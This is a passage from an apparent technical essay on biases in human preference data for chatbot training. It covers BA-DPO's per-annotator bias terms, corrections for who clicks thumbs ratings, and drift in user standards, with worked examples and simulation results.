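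I expect a smaller gain with thumbs ratings because a click shows only which side of the threshold the answer fell on, while a judgment of length on a scale gives much more information about what the person perceived. The method also needs the complete sequence of items, which an annotation company has but a chatbot's feedback log usually lacks.

### Bias terms for annotators

Some of the trouble comes from raters who favour a particular feature, such as length or warmth. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extended DPO to handle this. The developer first declares a feature that a program can detect. Each annotator k then gets a number θ_k for how strongly they favour it, and the chance that they choose A over B becomes

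σ(reward gap + θ_k · (δ_A − δ_B)),

where δ is 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without. Training fits the policy and the θ_k together, and the developer keeps only the policy.

BA-DPO gives less weight to votes that are unsurprising given the annotator's bias. Suppose the policy has no preference between a long and a short answer, and an annotator has a bias θ of 1 toward length. In ordinary DPO, either choice would update the policy with a weight of 0.5. In BA-DPO, the weight drops to 0.27 if the annotator picks the long answer, because their bias partly explains the choice, and rises to 0.73 if they pick the short one.

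Votes can't fully determine the θ_k, because if we raise the reward of every long answer by c and lower every annotator's θ by c, all the predicted choices stay the same. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this shared constant is the only thing left undetermined about the θ_k, provided enough annotators judged the same pairs. We can therefore learn from the votes that one annotator likes length more than another does, but not whether they all like length too much or long answers really are better.

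The developer has to set that constant some other way. Ferrara and colleagues start every θ at zero and train from the reference model, which keeps the feature about as frequent as it was before. They can also aim for a chosen frequency. They call this choice a normative decision that can't be made from the labels.

The researchers tested BA-DPO on votes whose biases they had set themselves. They ended each answer in a dataset with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, then had 60 simulated annotators vote with those biases. In the smaller of the two models tested, ordinary DPO raised the probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%. With BA-DPO, it ended at 54% or 55%. Across both models, and for both gender and race, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused.

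Bias removal worked least well for race in the smaller model, where a third of the annotators had the opposite bias. Their votes partly cancelled the others', so the average vote understated the average bias, and the rest of the bias stayed in the policy.

The test with real people used 30,847 judgments from 227 annotators, with length as the declared feature. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Removing more is not necessarily better, since an older length correction removed 77% but left the policy's implied reward favouring shorter answers on pairs whose answers differed in length.

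One shared θ trained the policy about as well as a separate θ for each annotator, because the policy is never given the identity of the person who will judge it and can only learn what the annotators have in common. This is convenient for companies that don't keep annotators' identities.

BA-DPO wasn't designed for moving standards. Each θ_k is constant over time, and an overall change in strictness cancels in comparisons anyway. The method is better suited to a rater who is used to a warm chatbot and penalises any loss of warmth, because comparisons don't cancel that penalty. A developer could allow for change by giving each period its own θ. Ferrara and colleagues point out that the bias term also fits reward-model training, so it could be combined with offsets for thumbs. The open constant would then return in another form, because adding c to both the quality of every new-style answer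 and the threshold for that style would leave the predicted clicks unchanged.

### Correcting for who clicks

If dissatisfied users click k times as readily as satisfied ones, the approval rate among clickers is the same as if everyone's threshold were higher by ln k. As with r, the effect on the learned reward depends on what k varies with. A constant k doesn't change any ranking. A k that depends only on the prompt cancels in the best policy under a KL penalty, but a k that depends on the kind of answer can reverse the ranking. Selection is therefore a bigger problem for a company that wants to know how many users are satisfied than for one that only wants to rank answers to the same prompt.

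To address the measurement problem, Morandi and Viswanathan sort conversations by topic and try to estimate three numbers for each topic: the share of satisfied users, how often satisfied users click, and how often dissatisfied users click. The log contains only two numbers, the counts of ratings and of thumbs-up.

Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. It could be that 40% of users were satisfied and everyone clicked 10% of the time, or that 80% were satisfied and clicked 5% of the time, while the dissatisfied clicked 30% of the time. Both explanations fit the counts, and no amount of data of this kind would distinguish them.

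Morandi and Viswanathan solve this by adding rough prior knowledge about clicking. They assume that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with wide margins around both figures. They make no such assumption about the share of users who are satisfied.

To test this, they took 5,000 prompts with four answers each and counted an answer as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it 7 or more out of 10. They dropped about half the data because it fitted no clear topic. They then simulated clicks with different amounts of bias. The true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%. The table shows how far each estimate was from that share, in percentage points.

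| Largest k in any topic | Plain average of clicks | Adjusted for topic only | Adjusted with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The correction helps a great deal when dissatisfied users click more than satisfied ones, but when they don't, it increases the error from 2.5 points to 12.5. A company that doesn't know whether its dissatisfied users click more (k above 1) could therefore make its estimate worse by applying it. The test conditions were also fairly favorable, because with a maximum of 10 the typical k in the simulation was about 3, close to the assumed 2.5. Even so, the 95% range for the share of satisfied users ran from 38% to 72%.

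Morandi and Viswanathan expect the prior knowledge to carry over to new versions of a product as long as the feedback buttons stay the same, but it may not. If a disappointing update makes people angrier, they may click more readily, which would raise k even if the buttons stayed the same.

Even a perfect correction would leave the moving threshold in place, because it would estimate how many users were satisfied, and satisfaction depends on what users have come to expect. The proposed system also raises an alarm when approval in a topic changes, but the alarm can't distinguish worse answers from stricter users, and Morandi and Viswanathan haven't tested it.

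### Drift that a developer may want to keep

All of these methods treat a change in standards as an error, but it isn't always one. Someone who asked a chatbot for a paragraph in 2023 may now rely on it for a finished report, and an answer that would have pleased them then no longer meets their needs. This is why Chen and colleagues want raw figures reported beside adjusted ones. They add that pooling labels from different periods may help or hurt training, depending on what the developer wants the labels for.

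I think training should treat a general rise in strictness differently from a change in what people value. A general rise doesn't affect which of two answers is better, so removing it loses no information about the ranking. If people have started to care more about sources, the quality q of some answers has changed relative to others, and a reward model should learn that change. An offset for each year won't erase it, but a single reward fitted to all the years will average the old tastes with the new. Giving recent labels more weight would be better.

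Anchor items can help distinguish a general rise in strictness from a change in what people expect. Suppose one saved answer cites its sources and another doesn't, and both once had 70% approval. If both fall to 50%, people have probably become stricter in general. If the first stays at 70% and the second falls to 40%, they have probably begun to expect sources. A developer who subtracted the average fall from both would then be training the chatbot to meet outdated expectations.
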